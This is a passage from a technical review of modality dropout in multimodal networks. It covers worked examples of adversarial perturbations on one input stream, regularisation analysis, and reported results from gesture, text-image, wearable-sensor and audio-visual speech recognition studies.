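However, the mask also removes the incentive to spread reliance across the streams. A network could use the weights (1, 0) whenever the first stream is present and (0, 1) when only the second is. Its loss would be zero in all three cases for any input, the same as for the network that averages. A nonlinear network without a mask could do the same if it can recognise the placeholder. A network can therefore tolerate missing streams perfectly and still rely entirely on one stream when both are present,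 which is when an attacker alters that stream.

### One network under three failures

Even a network that relies evenly on its input streams can fail under attack. The following example uses invented numbers and does not model any real sensor. It adapts the data model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), in which inputs have many features that are each only weakly related to the answer.

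Let the correct answer z be +1 or −1. Each of two streams has 10,000 coordinates, each equal to 0.05z plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single coordinate is almost useless because its noise is 20 times as large as its signal. But averaging a stream's 10,000 coordinates reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, and multiplying this average by 20 gives an estimate of z with a standard deviation of 0.2. The network averages the two streams' estimates and outputs the sign of the result.

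With both streams intact, the result averages z with a standard deviation of 0.14, so it is about seven standard deviations from the wrong sign. Now suppose one stream fails while the other stays clean.

If the stream is blank, its estimate is 0 and the network's result averages z/2. The blank stream also adds no noise, so the result's standard deviation is 0.1. The average is still five standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the network gets the sign wrong about three times in ten million.

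If random noise adds +0.15 or −0.15 to each coordinate, the changes mostly cancel. They move the stream's estimate by about 0.03, which is small compared with its existing variation of 0.2.

An attacker can make changes of the same size but give them all the same sign. Shifting every coordinate by −0.15z moves the stream's average by −0.15z and its estimate by −3z, from z to −2z. The average of the two streams' estimates is then −z/2, and the network is wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

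| State of one stream | Its estimate | Network's result | Distance from the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | z | z | 7.1 standard deviations |
| Blank | 0 | z/2 | 5.0 |
| Random ±0.15 | z | z | 7.0 |
| Adversarial 0.15 | −2z | −z/2 | −3.5 (wrong) |

The attack moves the estimate by 3, while the random noise moves it by about 0.03. The ratio of 100 is the square root of the number of coordinates, as in the theorem from *Robustness of classifiers*. On any single coordinate, the attacker's shift is much smaller than the ordinary noise.

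Modality dropout would not have prevented this failure. The two streams are interchangeable, as are the coordinates within each. A linear model trained with both streams dropped at equal rates therefore has its lowest expected squared loss when all 20,000 weights are equal, and with those weights it would give the same answers as the network in the example.

Dropping streams during training would help a network that had started out relying only on the first stream. An attacker could bring that network's result to zero by shifting each coordinate of the first stream by 0.05, but would need a shift of 0.10 if the network relied equally on both streams. Relying on both would also let an attacker who controls only the second stream affect the result, which was impossible in the original network.

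A shift of 0.10 turns coordinates centred on 0.05z into coordinates centred on −0.05z, so the altered stream looks exactly like a genuine one with the opposite answer. If the attacker may have altered either stream, the network receives one stream for each answer and cannot distinguish the genuine one, so no training method could do better than chance.

Tsipras and colleagues proved a related limit for a single input. Besides the weak features, their data contain one strong feature that is correct 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate even under attack, provided the attacker cannot reverse that feature. A classifier that reaches 99% accuracy on clean data must also use the weak features, and its accuracy under attack is then at most 19%.

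### Typical and largest contributions

In the linear model, dropping a stream penalizes the average of sₖ² over the training examples, so it limits what the stream typically contributes on real data. An attacker exploits the largest contribution the stream can make under any permitted change, including on inputs that never occur in the training data.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give an exact formula for the worst case. If an attacker may change each coordinate of stream i by up to ε, it becomes

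(|y − S| + ε Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|)².

The attacker shifts every coordinate in whichever direction is harmful given its weight, so the absolute values of the weights add up. The attack term depends only on the weights, whereas the dropping penalty also depends on the data. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, each weight is 0.001, so the weights sum to 10. Shifting every coordinate by 0.15 therefore changes the network's result by 1.5, although the stream normally contributes only about 0.5.

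Large weights can also cancel out on real data. Suppose two coordinates of a stream always have the same value x, and the model gives them weights of 100 and −99. Together they contribute x, the same as with weights of 1 and 0, so dropping the whole stream changes both models' predictions by the same amount. But an attacker who raises the first coordinate by ε and lowers the second by ε moves the first model's prediction by 199ε, compared with ε for the second model.

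Other kinds of training do penalise such weights. The table leaves out factors that depend on the drop rate and gives averages over the data. For the cancelling pair, x is 1.

| Training method | Term for one stream | Weights 100 and −99 | 10,000 weights of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the whole stream | (Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)² | 1 | 0.26 |
| Dropping single coordinates | Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ² | 19,801 | 0.01 |
| Adding noise of variance σ² | σ² Σⱼ wⱼ² | 19,801σ² | 0.01σ² |
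| Training on worst-case changes | ε Σⱼ \|wⱼ\|, inside the square | 199ε | 10ε |

Dropping single coordinates or adding noise would discourage the cancelling pair. Neverova and colleagues obtained their best results by combining ModDrop with ordinary dropout, which may suppress such weights. But neither dropping coordinates nor adding noise does much about thousands of tiny weights acting together. Both methods penalize the square of each weight, which is negligible for a weight of 0.001, while an attacker benefits from the sum of the weights' absolute values.

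The penalty for dropping single coordinates comes from *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013). Wager and colleagues call it adaptive because it scales each squared weight by the squared values of its feature in the data. A feature that is usually zero can therefore have a large weight while adding little to the penalty, which they consider an advantage. They ran a simulation with 50 useful features, each active in only 4% of examples. On test examples in which a useful feature was active, dropout reached 73% accuracy, compared with 66% for a standard penalty on squared weights.

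Dropout penalizes weights on rare features lightly, which helps the network use those features but also helps an attacker. If a feature is 1 in 4% of examples and 0 otherwise, a weight of 5 on it incurs the same dropout penalty as a weight of 1 on a feature that is always 1, since 0.04 × 5² = 1. But a small change to the rare feature moves the prediction five times as far as the same change to the constant one. The corresponding risk for a whole stream is a pattern that seldom occurs in real recordings but strongly affects the network when it does.

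Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared random and worst-case training on a network that reads handwritten digits. Their attack shifts each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. A network without special training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Training with random shifts of the same size lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on the attack itself lowered it to 17.9%. They explain that random noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum, so many of the noisy examples are no harder than clean ones. They also state that ordinary dropout does not significantly reduce vulnerability to attack. They did not test dropping whole streams, but the linear formulas give little reason to expect more from it.

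### When tolerance of absence would limit an attack

For some restricted attackers, the dropping loss bounds the damage. In *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020) consider an adversary who multiplies each input by a random factor. With drop rate δ, each factor must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − δ) and average 1, and the adversary must draw the factors independently of each other and of the data. For linear regression, logistic regression and related models, Blanchet and colleagues prove that the most harmful choice is dropout itself, which sets each factor to 0 with probability δ and to 1/(1 − δ) otherwise. This is because the loss is a convex function of the factors, so for a fixed average, the expected loss is greatest when each factor takes only its two extreme values.

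For a linear model, the same argument works with one factor for each stream. Without rescaling, the factor lies between 0 and 1 and averages p. So if a stream fades by random factors in this range that average at least p, the expected loss of a model trained with modality dropout cannot exceed its expected loss under dropping. This guarantee doesn't cover the attack in the example, because the attack adds a shift instead of scaling the data, and the attacker chooses the shift according to the correct answer.

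Against an attacker who can add shifts, a bound for the linear model needs a condition on the data. Let d be the number of coordinates in stream i, and let λ be the smallest average square of the stream along any direction of unit length. Then

ε Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| ≤ ε √(d/λ) × (root mean square of sᵢ).

A stream's typical contribution thus limits its worst-case contribution if the stream has few coordinates, it varies substantially in every direction, and the permitted change is small. For ten uncorrelated measurements with variance 1 and an ε of 0.15, the attacker can move the prediction by at most 0.47 times the stream's typical contribution. For the stream with 10,000 coordinates, the factor is 15, which is too large to guarantee anything. When two coordinates are always equal, as in the pair with weights of 100 and −99, λ is zero and there is no bound. The bound is weak for images because they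 have many pixels and neighbouring pixels are often nearly equal.

Nonlinear networks need a limit on how quickly their features can change. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analyse networks that encode two streams separately and pass the joined features to a linear classifier. They prove that any change to stream 1 that reverses the answer must have a length of at least

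M / (c₁τ₁).

M is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival when both streams are clean. c₁ measures how strongly the classifier weights stream 1's features when it compares these two classes. The Lipschitz constant τ₁ limits how far the evidence from stream 1 can move per unit of change in the input. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the result is 1 on clean data and moves by at most 0.1 per unit of length. The bound is therefore a length of 10, or 0.10 per coordinate, which is exactly the shift that brings the result to zero.

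Modality dropout can lower c₁ if stream 1 was dominant, but it does not directly restrict τ₁, because it never trains the network on small changes to a stream. An encoder can produce moderate features on every training example and still produce very different ones when the input changes slightly.

Testing a network with a blank stream is also not enough to show that it can withstand attacks. Suppose a network adds up the contributions of its streams, a blank stream contributes nothing, and the correct answer leads by R when stream i is blank. The network tolerates the absence if R is greater than 0. It withstands every permitted attack on stream i if R is greater than B, the most that the altered stream can contribute against the correct answer. In the example, R is 0.5 on average and B is 1, so the average lead is large enough to tolerate a missing stream but too small to withstand every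 permitted attack.

A designer could reduce B by capping each stream's contribution at its normal level. With two equal streams, the altered one can still cancel the clean one, but with three, the two clean streams outweigh it. The linear model cannot learn such a cap from dropped streams, however high the drop rate, because its contributions have no upper limit as the input grows.

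## Experiments on gesture recognition and other classification tasks

Neverova and colleagues first tried ModDrop on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. To imitate four streams, they cut each image into quarters and gave each quarter its own input layer, with shared layers on top. They trained two versions of this network, both with ordinary dropout on 20% of the pixels. In one version, they also blanked each quarter with probability 10%. Each version made 102 errors on the 10,000 complete test images. The researchers then hid whole quarters or applied 50% pepper noise to them. The table gives the error rates in percent.

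| Quarters affected | Hidden, without ModDrop | Hidden, with ModDrop | Noisy, without ModDrop | Noisy, with ModDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 10.74 | 2.30 | 1.74 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 35.91 | 7.19 | 2.93 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 68.03 | 24.88 | 4.37 | 3.56 |
| 4 | – | – | 7.27 | 6.42 |

Hiding one quarter raised the error rate by 9.72 percentage points without ModDrop and by 1.28 with it, an 87% smaller increase. ModDrop also helped with inputs that were rare in training. With a drop rate of 10%, only 0.36% of training examples have exactly three of the four quarters missing, yet ModDrop cut the error rate on such inputs by almost two thirds.

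The gains under noise were much smaller, because the network without ModDrop already coped fairly well. With one quarter of the image noisy, ModDrop prevented one in four of the additional errors. Pepper noise normally means turning randomly chosen pixels black, and in MNIST black is zero. The noise therefore does almost the same thing as ordinary dropout, which both networks had trained with, only at a higher rate. It is more like partly missing input than the static or blur of a faulty camera.

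### Gestures with sound

The main experiment used ChaLearn 2014, a dataset of 13,858 Italian conversational gestures recorded with a depth camera. The network had to recognise 20 kinds of gesture and ignore other movements. Its inputs were separate video streams of the left and right hands, and a stream of body pose (joint positions, which software computes from the depth images). Neverova and colleagues added sound from an earlier release of the dataset, in which people say a word or phrase with the same meaning as the gesture.

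Both versions again used 20% ordinary dropout, and ModDrop removed each stream with probability 10%. The table gives the percentage of short video segments each version classified correctly.

| Stream affected | Missing, without ModDrop | Missing, with ModDrop | Noisy, without ModDrop | Noisy, with ModDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.77 | 96.81 | 96.77 | 96.81 |
| Left hand | 89.09 | 91.87 | 95.36 | 95.75 |
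| Right hand | 81.25 | 85.36 | 95.48 | 95.92 |
| Both hands | 53.13 | 73.28 | 94.55 | 95.06 |
| Body pose | 38.41 | 92.82 | 93.31 | 94.28 |
| Sound | 84.10 | 92.59 | 94.76 | 94.96 |

Body pose was the dominant stream. Without it, the ordinary network was only 38.41% accurate, although the hands and sound contained enough information for 92.82% accuracy. Noise again had little effect, lowering the ordinary network's accuracy by 3.5 points in the worst case. ModDrop recovered about one of those points.

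This comparison has no single-stream baseline, but Neverova and colleagues report Jaccard scores elsewhere for networks trained on fewer streams. Those scores seem comparable with the ones here, since the complete network scores 0.880 in both places.

| Missing from the ModDrop network | Its Jaccard index | Separately trained network | Its Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.854 | Pose and hands | 0.859 |
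| Body pose | 0.859 | Hands only | 0.825 |
| Both hands | 0.680 | Pose only | 0.827 |

Without sound, the ModDrop network did almost as well as one trained without it. Without body pose, it beat the hands-only network, as expected, since it still had sound. Without the hands, ModDrop raised the score from 0.466, but the network still did far worse than one trained on pose alone, even though it also had sound.

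The drop rate may explain part of this. If the four streams are dropped independently at 10%, 7.3% of training examples lack only body pose, but just 0.8% lack only the two hand streams, so the network rarely trained without any video.

The 92.82% result without body pose may greatly overstate how well the system would perform if its skeleton tracker failed. The system uses the joint positions to find the hands and crop the video around them. In the test, the network lost the pose data but still received correctly cropped hands. If the tracker failed in use, the hand videos would probably fail too.

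Neverova and colleagues won the 2014 ChaLearn contest against 16 other teams with an entry that did not use ModDrop. They added ModDrop afterwards, along with a larger network and other changes. They tested random noise but no attacks, and the noise did little damage even to the network trained without ModDrop. These experiments therefore do not show how either network would respond to a perturbation computed from its own gradients.

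### Text and images, with a matched baseline

Sui and colleagues centred their study on the single-stream baseline. They tested nine architectures on each of three datasets, giving 27 settings. The datasets were Hateful Memes, SNLI-VE (judging whether a picture supports or contradicts a sentence) and IU-XRay (chest X-rays with written reports). In each setting they trained a fusion network on text and images, and a second network on text alone. The text-only network had the same architecture but received an empty input in place of the image during both training and testing. They then removed the images from the fusion network's test data.

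The text-only network scored higher than the fusion network without its image in all 27 settings. On average, removing the image lowered the fusion network's score by 4.7 F1 points, but the complete fusion network was only 1.4 points better than the text-only one. Training a network only on text therefore avoided about 3.3 points of the loss.

Individual results differ widely from the average. With one simple architecture on Hateful Memes, the text-only network scored 68.99 and the fusion network without its image 68.96, a gap well within the variation between training runs. The largest gaps are on SNLI-VE, where text alone is unusually strong because the wording of the sentences gives away some of the answers. But Sui and colleagues found the same order on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Accuracy was 50.8% with both streams, 47.2% for the text-only network and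 38.9% for the fusion network without the picture. The order also held when they removed the text instead of the image, in tests of one architecture on the three main datasets.

None of these fusion networks had practised with missing images. For three architectures on SNLI-VE, Sui and colleagues also trained a version that had. It minimises a paired loss,

L = L(text, image) + 0.5 · L(text, ⊥),

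which, unlike the one Gu and colleagues used, never removes the text. The F1 scores below compare it with ordinary training.

| Architecture | Text-only network | Image missing, ordinary | Image missing, paired loss | Both streams, ordinary | Both streams, paired loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 81.85 | 66.35 | 79.92 | 86.64 | 85.70 |
| CLIP with averaged features | 76.52 | 74.15 | 76.31 | 76.62 | 75.22 |
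| BLIP-2 | 77.51 | 70.64 | 75.05 | 81.72 | 81.19 |

For the cross-attention network, the paired loss raised the score by 13.57 points when the image was missing and lowered it by 0.94 when the image was present. With the image missing, the loss closed 88% of this network's gap to its text-only baseline, 91% of CLIP's and 64% of BLIP-2's. CLIP and BLIP-2 are large networks pretrained on images with text.

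Oddly, after paired training, the CLIP network did better without the image (76.31) than with it (75.22), and the text-only network beat it in both cases. The image had added only 0.1 points to CLIP's score on this dataset to begin with, so a designer might as well have used text alone.

Other remedies were weaker or less consistent. On Hateful Memes, the cross-attention network scored 57.63 when an empty input replaced the missing image. Three more elaborate methods for missing streams scored between 47.58 and 56.60, while the text-only network reached 68.41. Sui and colleagues' own method changes a network after training by rotating part of one layer's weights towards those of the text-only network. On SNLI-VE, it raised the cross-attention network's score without the image from 66.35 to 74.41 and lowered its score with the image by only 0.11 points, but it barely improved BLIP-2.

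They also applied this edit to the cross-attention network already trained with the paired loss. The resulting network scored 80.09 without the image and 86.51 with it, close to the original 86.64. So at least in this case, the edit recovered most of the accuracy lost on complete input.

### Wearable sensors

The paired loss is different from random dropping. *PULSE* (Liang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that compare random dropping with an otherwise identical network trained without it, carefully enough to say how certain the gain is. The researchers recorded volunteers doing everyday tasks, such as packing luggage or clearing a table, and trained networks to recognise which of eight scenarios a recording shows. The four streams are whole-body motion capture, muscle activity in the right forearm, eye tracking and inertial sensors on the hands.

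The experiment compared the same late-fusion network trained without modality dropout and with it at a drop rate of 0.3. It used five-fold cross-validation over 33 volunteers, with the networks tested only on people who were not in the training data. Each fold used three random starts, and the test recordings were the same for every combination of streams. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the eight scenarios. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if dropout had no effect.

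| Streams available | Without dropout | With dropout | Folds improved | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.460 | 0.480 | 4 of 5 | 0.306 |
| All but motion capture | 0.282 | 0.338 | 4 of 5 | 0.040 |
| All but muscle activity | 0.469 | 0.466 | 3 of 5 | 0.776 |
| All but eye tracking | 0.452 | 0.453 | 2 of 5 | 0.975 |
| All but inertial sensors | 0.364 | 0.438 | 4 of 5 | 0.093 |
| Motion capture only | 0.347 | 0.394 | 4 of 5 | 0.189 |
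| Muscle activity only | 0.115 | 0.153 | 5 of 5 | 0.036 |
| Inertial sensors only | 0.271 | 0.318 | 4 of 5 | 0.153 |

Dropout helped most when one of the two informative streams was missing. Losing muscle activity or eye tracking barely affected either network's performance, so dropout could do little to improve it.

Only two of the eight differences have a p-value below 0.05, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for eight comparisons. One of them also has little practical interest, since a score of 0.153 is barely better than guessing among eight scenarios. Still, a test with five folds can only detect large effects, and the average score rose in seven of the eight rows. Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with finger pressure as a fifth stream. The average score then rose in all ten combinations they tested, with the largest gain, from 0.275 to 0.374,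 coming without motion capture. Dropout probably helps here, but the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

This comparison has no single-stream baseline. In a separate experiment, a network trained only on motion capture reached 0.449, compared with 0.394 for the dropout network given only that stream. Networks trained on the inertial sensors or muscle activity alone were also slightly ahead, with 0.332 against 0.318 and 0.202 against 0.153, respectively. The architectures and recordings differ, so these gaps are only a rough guide, but they suggest that dropout left some information in the remaining stream unused, as in ModDrop's test without the hands.

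### New conditions: cartoons and motors

A stream may also go missing when test conditions differ from those in training. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) study networks under such changes in conditions. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods.

One dataset shows humans, animals and cartoon characters performing the same seven actions. The networks train on two of these groups and are tested on the third. With video and sound, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 68.9%. Across the nine methods, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 3.2 points without sound and by 36.5 to 43.9 points without video.

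The baseline suggests that the 40-point loss reflects how little the sound reveals about the action, rather than a much worse failure of fusion than those in the text-and-image study. The ordinarily trained fusion network was 28.54% accurate with sound alone, and a network trained only on sound, with a stronger audio encoder, reached 28.51%. Video alone gave 66.75%. The sound holds little information about the action that carries over to a new group, and the fusion network seems to use what there is.

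Dong and colleagues report that random modality dropout reduces the damage from missing streams. On this dataset, however, no dropout method could probably recover much of the loss when the video is missing, judging by the sound-only baseline. Blurring the video lowered scores by 8 to 13 points, far less than removing it did.

A similar test involved diagnosing faults in electric motors from vibration and sound. The networks were trained under one operating condition and tested under another. One of the nine methods, MBCD, combines an adaptive form of modality dropout with a teacher network and other additions.

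| Input | Ordinary training | MBCD | Range of the other seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both streams | 45.1% | 63.3% | 49.5–58.7% |
| Vibration missing | 20.1% | 53.1% | 16.1–33.0% |
| Sound missing | 46.3% | 16.2% | 38.6–67.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 16.8% | 17.2% | 16.6–27.6% |

MBCD was the most accurate method on complete input and by far the best without vibration. But it was the worst without sound, which the other methods mostly didn't need. It seems to have learned to depend on sound instead of vibration. Training with dropped streams therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will tolerate the loss of each stream, particularly if an adaptive rule decides what to drop.

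MBCD tolerated missing vibration data but did no better than ordinary training under noise. These results cover only one pair of operating conditions, and MBCD's other components may explain part of the pattern. Dong and colleagues give no single-stream baseline for the motors.

In several of these tests, removing a stream improved the result. One method improved from 56.1% to 67.6% on the motors when the sound was removed. In a sentiment task that moved from English to Chinese videos, removing the text improved or preserved the accuracy of all nine methods, presumably because the text features did not transfer between languages. The most useful stream also varies between similar tasks. It was usually vibration for the motors, but the written complaint for the trucks in Zafar and colleagues' study.

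### Missing scan types

Medical image segmentation classifies each pixel of a scan, and hospitals often lack one of the scan types that a network was trained on. *ModDrop++* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) adapts ModDrop to this problem, outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in several types of MRI scan. Unlike in plain ModDrop, the network receives a mask showing which scans are available and uses it to rescale its filters. An additional loss term pulls the features from an incomplete set of scans towards those from the same patient's complete set. Training a single network is appealing in large part because the natural baseline, a separate network for every combination of scans, would require 15 networks for four scan types.

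### When dropping helps or hurts on complete input

On complete inputs, ModDrop made no difference for digits and added 0.04 points for gestures. Pretraining each stream separately helped the gestures much more, raising accuracy from 91.94% to 94.96% before any kind of dropout was added. In the wearable-sensor study, modality dropout raised the score on complete input by 0.019, which could easily be chance. The paired loss lowered the complete-input score in all three text-and-image networks, by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and *AffectVerse* found larger declines at higher drop rates. Some decline is to be expected, since the same weights have to handle both complete and incomplete inputs.

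Modality dropout can help on complete input if the network would otherwise rely too much on a stream that is unreliable at test time. When Dong and colleagues trained networks on animals and cartoons and tested them on humans, most became more accurate once the sound was removed. A network that relied less on sound would probably have done better with both streams present. Speech recognisers can similarly lose accuracy by relying on a noisy sound track when the lips are clearly visible.

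The amount of training data may also matter. The wearable-sensor networks were trained on a few hundred recordings and tested on new people, so dropout had plenty of overfitting to prevent. SNLI-VE has more than 350,000 training examples, so dropout has less to prevent and its harm is easier to see. This is a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways and none varied the amount of data.

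Whether the paired loss is worth using depends on how often the image is missing. For the cross-attention network, it adds 13.57 F1 points when the image is missing and subtracts 0.94 when it is present, so it raises the F1 score averaged over both cases once about 6% of inputs lack their image. The threshold is about 11% for BLIP-2 and 39% for CLIP, but a designer who expected to lose 39% of images would do better to train on text alone.

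## Experiments on audio-visual speech recognition

An audio-visual speech recogniser transcribes speech using the audio and a video of the speaker's lips. The audio is much more useful than the video. Sounds such as "p" and "b", or "f" and "v", look the same on the lips, so the video often leaves several words possible. Shi and colleagues reached a word error rate of 26.9% for lip-reading on LRS3, a dataset of TED talks, compared with 1.3% for their best audio-only recogniser.

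Video therefore adds little when the sound is clean but a great deal when it is noisy. In *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Shi, Hsu and Mohamed (2022) measured this with two versions of AV-HuBERT on LRS3.

| Sound | Word error rate, sound only | Word error rate, sound and video |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Noisy (average of four noise types at five levels) | 25.8% | 5.8% |
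| A second speaker, equally loud | 37.3% | 2.9% |
| Babble with ten times the power of the speech | 97.5% | 34.9% |

The benefit of video is clearest when there is a second speaker, because lip movements show which voice to transcribe. A recogniser that receives only sound lacks this information.

The video stream is often missing because people turn their cameras off, walk out of the picture or cover their mouths. The audio is seldom missing but often noisy. Most research on modality dropout for speech has therefore focused on missing video.

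### From early practice to AV-HuBERT

*Lip Reading Sentences in the Wild* (Chung et al., 2017) trained a recogniser with both streams, with sound alone and with video alone, each a third of the time. Its word error rate was 13.9% with both streams and 17.7% with sound alone. The paper gives no result for a network trained only on sound, so it is unclear whether 17.7% is a good result for sound alone.

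Makino and colleagues (2019) dropped the video for whole utterances and compared their network with one trained only on sound. Their audio-visual network had an error rate of 20.5% with both streams and 24.0% without video, while the sound-only network reached 21.5%, so the simpler network was the better choice when video was missing. *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Chang, Braga and colleagues, 2023) collected these figures and found a larger gap in another study from 2019. Zhang and colleagues (2019) dropped single video frames, and their network's error rate without video was 71.8%, against 35.8% for training on sound alone.

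AV-HuBERT drops either stream during training, and its ablation tests the model when the sound is missing. Modality dropout lowered the lip-reading error rate by only 1.7 points on the test set, but by 8.4 points on the validation set, from 55.2% to 46.8%. The test result is probably the better guide, because the test speakers are all new. Shi and colleagues took the validation clips at random from the training partition, so many of the speakers probably also appear in the training data, and they used these clips to tune the model. In a separate experiment, the lip-reading error rate was 18.0% for familiar speakers and 30.5% for new ones.

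AV-HuBERT's architecture also limits the audio stream. Video passes through a deep encoder, but audio passes through only a single linear layer, so that it contributes simple features. The ablation keeps this layer, so it measures what modality dropout adds to a network that already limits its dominant stream.

Shi and colleagues also compared AV-HuBERT with a single-stream baseline at recognising speech from sound alone. The baseline, a network pretrained on sound alone with training targets taken from AV-HuBERT, had an error rate of 3.8%, compared with 4.6% for AV-HuBERT. They suggest that the difference may arise because they had tuned AV-HuBERT for lip-reading.

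### A test that puts conditions in order

Earlier papers supported their claims of robustness with different comparisons. Some showed that a network did better with video than without it, which can be true just because the network fails when the video disappears. Others showed that a network with both streams beat one with sound alone, which doesn't measure how well the network copes with missing video. Chang and colleagues replaced these comparisons with the principle that extra video, at training or test time, must never make performance worse. This principle gives two requirements.

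1. In every test condition, the network trained with video must have an error rate no higher than that of the same architecture trained only on sound.
2. If one test condition includes all the video frames of another and possibly more, the error rate must be no higher in the condition with more video.

The second requirement applies only to some pairs of conditions. A clip with complete video ranks above a clip that lacks its first half, but a clip without the first half and a clip without the second half are not ranked against each other. Chang and colleagues tested six patterns of loss: whole videos missing at random, single frames missing at random, a continuous stretch missing at the start, middle or end, and frames missing at regular intervals. They counted two error rates as equal if either fell within the other's 95% confidence interval.

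The pattern of frame loss matters as well as the amount. Losing every second frame does little damage, but losing half of the frames in one stretch leaves whole words without any video.

The networks trained on 100,000 hours of YouTube video. In one comparison, Chang and colleagues tested an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a recording step by step, without video on speech mixed with equally loud babble. When trained only on sound, it had a word error rate of 46.38%. Training with video raised the rate to 51.53%. Dropping whole videos during training lowered it to 48.13%, which still fails the first requirement. Training only on sound was therefore the better choice in this case, as it was in Makino and colleagues' experiment.

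Conformers, which combine attention with convolution, did better. The table gives word error rates at the same noise level, with frames missing at regular intervals. All the networks that use video concatenate the video and audio features.

| Training | All video | Half the frames missing | No video | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 33.54 | 33.54 | 33.54 | – |
| Video, no dropout | 24.96 | 25.90 | 35.51 | No |
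| Whole videos dropped | 24.33 | 26.66 | 31.67 | Yes |
| Single frames dropped | 27.58 | 27.56 | 32.54 | No |
| Whole videos or whole sound tracks dropped | 23.64 | 25.36 | 33.55 | Yes |
| Cascade, whole videos dropped | 26.12 | 28.73 | 31.08 | Yes |

Dropping whole videos during training slightly lowered the Conformer's error rate on complete input. Without video, the network beat the one trained only on sound by almost two points. It also met the standard at all four noise levels and under all six patterns of loss.

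Frame dropout failed because the network did worse when it had more video. Its error rate fell from 27.58% to 26.51% when an eighth of the frames were missing. The best version of frame dropout removed 90% of frames during training, so the network almost never saw a complete video or an entirely empty one. Even the empty video, the more likely of the two, has a probability of only 0.9⁵¹², or about 4 in 10²⁴, for a clip of 512 frames.

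The way the streams merge can matter more than dropout. Chang and colleagues also built a Conformer that merges sound and video by cross-modal attention. On clean speech without video, its error rate was 98.33%, compared with 17.34% for the same architecture trained on sound alone. Dropping whole videos during training lowered the error rate to 20.14%, but the network still failed the test. Even with complete video, it did worse than the sound-only network. Cross-attention also produced the largest loss in Sui and colleagues' text-and-image networks.

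### Cascades

Chang and colleagues' alternative to relying on dropout is a cascade, which gives the network two explicit routes. A sound encoder A processes the sound a, and a second encoder B adds the video v if there is any. For each frame, the cascade computes

A(a) if the video frame is missing, and B(A(a), v) otherwise.

One can train the cascade in two passes, first the sound encoder and then, with everything else frozen, the encoder that adds video. Without video, the cascade then produces exactly the same output as the sound-only network, so it cannot do worse. But with complete video and loud babble, its error rate was 30.06%, compared with 24.96% for an ordinary network.

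Training both encoders together, while randomly routing whole clips around the second one, removes the formal guarantee but lowered the error rate to 26.12%. This version passed the ordering test for every architecture and noise level Chang and colleagues tried, including the attention-based Conformer.

The cascade needs information about which video frames are missing, which a separate face tracker provided in these experiments. This information acts as an availability mask and has the same weakness with frozen or altered video. Chang and colleagues did not test blurred or shaking video.

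Passing the test is also weak evidence that a recogniser is good. The ordinary Conformer failed, yet its error rate with half its frames missing (25.90%) was slightly lower than the cascade's with none missing (26.12%). More seriously, a network that ignores video would pass, because its error rate would equal the sound-only baseline in every condition and both requirements allow equality.

### Tolerance by neglect

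In *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that dropout does push recognisers in this direction. Their recordings are of several people chatting in Mandarin near a television in living rooms. The microphones and cameras are far from the speakers, and almost half of the speech in the test set overlaps with other speech.

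Five recognisers were trained with video drop rates from 0 to 0.7, and each was tested with different amounts of video missing, from none to all. Higher drop rates reduced errors when most or all of the video was missing, but increased them when the video was complete or nearly complete. As the drop rate rose, the error rate varied less with the amount of missing video, moving towards the constant error rate of a sound-only recogniser.

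Better use of the remaining frames could in principle explain a flatter curve, so Dai and colleagues compared the recognisers more directly with the sound-only one. As the dropout rate rose, the networks' transcripts and internal features became more similar to those of the sound-only recogniser, even when the video was complete.

A further experiment gives the character error rates for several training methods.

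| Training | No frames missing | 25% | 50% | 75% | All missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |
| Video, no dropout | 21.14 | 23.77 | 25.57 | 25.87 | 26.65 |
| Frames dropped in every example | 23.26 | 23.68 | 24.27 | 24.95 | 25.91 |
| Frames dropped in half of the examples | 21.72 | 22.56 | 23.37 | 24.46 | 25.64 |
| Dropout with distillation | 21.11 | 21.77 | 22.78 | 24.02 | 25.45 |
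| The same, with an adapter | 21.11 | 21.77 | 22.78 | 24.02 | 24.94 |

Without dropout, complete video lowers the error rate by 3.99 points compared with sound alone. When frames are dropped in every training example, the network still uses video, but the benefit falls by more than half, to 1.87 points. When half of the examples stay complete, most of the benefit remains.

The remedy is distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The teacher is the recogniser trained on complete video. The student has the same architecture and starts from the teacher's weights, but receives examples with missing frames. Besides the usual recognition loss, it minimises the difference between its own internal features and those the teacher computes from the complete clip:

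L = 0.9 · L(recognition) + 0.1 · L(difference from the teacher).

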